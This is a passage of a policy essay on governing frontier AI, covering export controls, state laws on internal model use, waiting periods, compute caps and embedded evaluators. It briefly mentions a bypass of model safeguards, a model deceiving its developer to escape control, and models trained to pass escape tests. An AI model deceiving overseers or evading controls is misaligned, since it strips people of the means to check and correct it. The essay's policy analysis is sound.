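Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s. If these ran at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. But on the earlier estimate, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would now produce an equally capable model, and that would take about four months. A Chinese lab with the best current methods could therefore train a strong model on rented chips without exceeding the threshold, though it would have little compute left for experiments.

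Early signs suggest that the rule matters. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train models at home and run them overseas. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres.

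The rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipping chips to China. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows who will use the compute, and a customer can hide its ownership and might also split its orders among unconnected data centres. The bureau requires suppliers to investigate their customers, but many suppliers are outside the United States and profit from the sales.

### The order to cut off foreign users

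On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

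The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported the same reason. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, known software weaknesses. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government may have had evidence that it didn't share, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified.

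In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, discusses the order as an "unprecedented" use of export controls. The order was almost the reverse of the diffusion rule, which restricted where the weights could go but did not restrict API customers or most foreign staff.

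Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. The 18-day suspension showed that a government can stop remote use of a model almost at once. But everyone lost access, including Americans, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users quickly enough.

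### What China restricts

China has had the legal power to block some AI exports since 2020, when it added certain personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese export laws. Reviews like this can affect staff and technical knowledge as well as software, because a foreign buyer usually wants all three.

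The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. Such advice could slow the spread of methods through job changes and conversation.

None of this has stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on publishing the next model would affect customers and researchers worldwide, and other Chinese labs that learn from it.

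### Rules for models that never go on sale

Export controls limit where a model can go, but a government may also want to know about models that stay inside a lab. In December, Anthropic chose to publish measurements of three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best model on sale.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Labs have little guidance where the word is ambiguous, but newer laws address internal use more directly.

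California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting around human oversight, and must consider these risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. They must publish a more detailed report on a model only when they make that model available to others.

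Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, even if no customer was using the model. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens these duties too, because SB 53 defines a model as "frontier" only if its training passed the 10^26 threshold. A lab that had trained one model above the threshold would still need a framework, but the framework wouldn't have to cover a smaller model that was better at research. State officials must recommend changes to the definition each year from 2027, so California could change the law to cover such models.

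New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely, including on risks from internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It doesn't require a lab to get permission before its staff use a new model.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the legal briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who examines a whole company could check whether it follows its own rules for unreleased models, which testing each new product can't show. How much the audits add depends on how far they look beyond products on sale. If research speeds up, an annual audit could also miss several generations of models.

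The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess these risks throughout a model's development, protect its weights before release, and give the EU a full report when they put the model on the European market.

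The EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover a model that never reaches the EU market. Its explanatory text excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exclusion covers its automated researcher, but a regulator could reply that the researcher is essential to a product because the lab couldn't build its chatbot without it. The act doesn't clearly settle this, so a lab has some legal incentive to sell an older model in Europe and keep the automated researcher that improved it in-house.

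### Fewer customers abroad

Export limits can push a lab further towards internal use. In the earlier example, a lab with 100 units of compute kept 50 and rented out 50 at a price of 10 each. Suppose 20 of the rented units went to foreign customers, a new rule bans those sales, and domestic customers don't want to rent any more. The lab now keeps 70 units, so its internal research gets 40% more compute. The total value to the lab only falls from 1,250 to 1,210, because it can use those 20 units almost as profitably itself.

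The lab would lose much more cash than value. Its rental income would fall from 500 to 300, and it would have to raise the difference from investors. A lab that depends on foreign revenue to pay for chips might therefore have less compute for research a few years later. The June order also barred foreign staff from using the models, so it limited internal research as well as sales. An order that covered only customers would have let the lab's researchers keep using a tool that nobody else could use.

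The security case for government controls is strongest for weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that even one theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. People with the weights can also remove safeguards more easily than API customers can. Keeping weights secure gives governments time to learn what each generation can do before it spreads. A lab should lose fairly few foreign sales, because it can serve most customers abroad from data centres in the United States or allied countries.

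Stopping remote use has greater drawbacks than controlling the weights. The bureau pointed out that foreign users may discover beneficial applications that American companies wouldn't, and a lab can suspend an API customer later if a danger appears. For an ordinary chatbot, these are good reasons to control the weights and leave the API open.

The case is weaker for an automated researcher. If a foreign lab rents one for a month and learns a much better way to train models, suspending its account won't take the method back. A government that worries about this could allow research on medicines or materials while restricting work on AI itself, but it would have to rely on the seller to tell the two apart.

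## Which arrangements between hoarding and free sale have been proposed?

Export controls and disclosure laws mostly leave a lab free to decide who else uses its automated researcher. Several proposals would limit that choice without making the lab sell to everyone or publish its weights.

### Serving internal models to rivals

Under internal model transparency, a proposal from 2026, a lab would have to serve a model to researchers at rival labs once it uses that model internally. Labs do roughly the opposite when they ban the use of their models to build competing ones.

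Suppose Anthropic's model is better at coding and Google's is better at science. Without the rule, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Google. Under the rule, Google can use the coding model too, and combine it with scientific data that Anthropic lacks. Google then benefits from Anthropic's spending on coding without paying for it, which economists call free-riding. A lab that expects its rivals to do this will spend less on models that speed up AI research, and more on things it doesn't have to share. This should slow the race without anyone ordering the labs to slow down.

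To use invented numbers, suppose a better automated researcher costs a lab 30 to build and gives it an advantage over rivals worth 50. The lab builds it, but if rivals get it on the same day, the advantage disappears, and the lab builds it only if sales bring in more than 30. The proposal concedes this weakness, because coding models earn the labs a lot of money.

A regulator would have to confirm that rivals get the same model as the lab's own staff. This is easier than judging whether the model is safe, but a lab could give rivals a weakened version or charge so much that nobody uses it. The author thinks these problems are solvable, but says the US government lacks the technical capacity to check whether labs follow rules on internal models.

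The main objection is that the rule would let lagging labs back into the race. The author accepts that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, and that a slowdown is harder to coordinate among more labs. But the author replies that labs will invest less in automated research once they can't keep the benefits to themselves. The author doesn't estimate how soon investment would fall, and it might fall too late if full automation is only a year or two away.

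### Publishing the research itself

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under "total research transparency", almost all AI research becomes public immediately, including code, experiments and training runs. Weights and some data stay secret.

Under one proposal, companies could train models and run experiments only in special research data centres. Anyone could buy compute there and experiment on the same unfinished models as the companies' own researchers. Information could leave the centres at only about one megabyte a second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 23 days, even using the whole connection.

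If all research were public, a lab would have less reason to race for better methods, since its rivals would see them at once. For example, many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but a lab might develop an unreadable method for fear that a competitor will do it first. With public research, the lab would see the competitor trying and could copy the result. Critics reply that being first would still be an advantage for a while.

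American and Chinese auditors would monitor the data centres, and the public could search the records for violations.

Publication would also spread dangerous methods. A secret project could copy them, or someone could use a new technique to make an existing open-weight model more dangerous, and nobody could undo the publication. The plan includes very rough guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, or 47% if auditors filtered what left the sites, or 14% if researchers had to stay on site without outside contact.

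They reply that secrecy strict enough to keep methods from leaking is extremely hard to achieve. They would rather limit the discovery of new methods, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. They also worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and think outsiders can't criticise safety claims properly without seeing the evidence. Their reply addresses the concern about secret projects better than the concern about open models, which people can already run outside any monitored data centre.

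### Waiting before a lab uses its own model

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend it.

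Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before its staff can use a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They can use it for safety work in the meantime. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the wait may grow longer.

How a wait affects the leader's advantage depends on who has to obey it. In the earlier example, two labs are three months apart, at levels 10 and 7, and an automated researcher raises a lab's pace from one unit a month to ten. The table shows their positions five months after the leader builds its automated researcher.

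| Rule | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the leader keeps its researcher | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the leader waits two months | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| Both labs wait two months | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| The leader shares immediately | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Both wait two months, then the leader shares | 42 | 39 | 3 |

A wait that applies to everyone delays the acceleration but doesn't reduce the value of being first. A lab that waits alone gives up much of its lead, so it has a commercial reason to want a law before accepting a 60-day wait. Combining the wait with internal model transparency delays the acceleration and also removes most of the leader's advantage.

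Waiting periods may gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Waits of 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because the labs would keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two.

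Anthropic's separate six-week delay in training its next model does even less by this measure. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since the next model may arrive six weeks late while research on later ones continues.

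Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay over six generations of models would be only 84 days.

Other forecasters would limit compute instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Labs could use the rest for safety research or customers, so the cap would also encourage selling. The lab in the earlier example could keep only 15 of its 100 units of compute, down from 50. If customers rented the other 85 at the same price, its total value would fall from 1,250 to about 1,130, but its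 rental income would rise from 500 to 850.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that using both would be best.

A regulator can't check whether a lab is following either rule without knowing how the lab uses its chips. A lab could obey a waiting period in its main data centre and break it in another. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that labs report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports.

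Another objection is that American limits would let China catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese companies would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to distil or steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having nine times as much AI compute, not a few months of research. That advantage would survive a delay if the chip controls held.

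### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside evaluators could examine an automated researcher even if the lab never sells it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of these evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators who work inside banks. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

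Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work and would publish its findings (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer.

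*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a workplace with some lab staff. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic replies that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a lab or depend on it financially, but that doesn't address friendships or Anthropic's power to withdraw access. Amodei's proposed law would remove that power by making access mandatory, and would let the government block dangerous internal use.

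Even independent evaluators may not know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of auditing is less developed than talk of it suggests. No settled method can measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a lab may have trained its models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra wants labs to publish more of the evidence so that other experts can help develop standards.

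### One joint project

Governments could also merge the leading Western labs into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. With one project, Western labs would not have to race each other, though teams inside the project might still compete.

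Hadshar and Davidson are less sure how pooling Western compute would affect the race with China. It could lengthen the American lead and allow time for a pause, but China might merge its own projects in response. A single project could also be more or less secure than several, because it would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more serious attacks.

They worry most about the power a single project would have. It would have no competitor to expose its misconduct and no commercial need to sell its best systems, and it would be closer to the US government. They tentatively conclude that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, but warn readers against being confident either way.

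One answer is to design the project so that many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access, while outside bodies limited its authority and inspected its work. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the project could ignore such rules once it was powerful enough, whereas competing labs have to sell to survive. Some readers think they undervalue another benefit of merging the labs, which is that it might greatly slow progress.

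Hadshar has since studied international versions. Forethought describes one modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Member countries would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and share votes in a coalition led by the United States. More countries would have a say, but they would still depend on one supplier.

### Could labs simply agree among themselves?

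Labs that agree to slow down may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which made subscriptions worth less. The alleged agreement was made largely in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for industry cooperation on 12 September, and the other companies' leaders responded favourably the same day.

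*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. Their argument therefore shouldn't apply to Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it might apply to a joint promise to wait 60 days. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions, while Altman said labs don't need to wait for one. A law would be safer for the labs than a private agreement, but Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

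The concern behind the lawsuit is reasonable even if the case fails. Owners of a technology can profit by agreeing to license less of it, as in the earlier licensing example. If the leading labs jointly withheld their automated researchers, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the labs were acting for safety or as a cartel. A waiver that covered talks about safety tests, but not about prices or customers, would carry less of this risk.

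### What each proposal would spread

| Proposal | What it spreads | Who gains | What stays with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model transparency | Use | Researchers at rival labs | Weights, methods and compute |
| Total research transparency | Knowledge, and use for those who can pay | Everyone | Weights and some data |
| Waiting period | Nothing directly | Everyone, through extra time | Everything, but it can't use a new model for AI research at once |
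| Cap on research compute | Use, if the lab rents out the spare chips | Customers | Weights, methods and the choice of which model to sell |
| Embedded evaluators | Oversight | Evaluators, and the public if they can publish | Everything else |
| Single joint project | The system and the knowledge | The labs that merge | Nothing separately, because the project owns it all |

None of these proposals would publish the weights of the best models. Most would do little for the hospital group that wants to rent a hundred automated researchers. Internal model transparency would give rights only to rival labs, and a cap on research compute might give the group more copies of an older model. Only total research transparency would let the group pay to work with the newest models, and that proposal depends on a deal between the United States and China.
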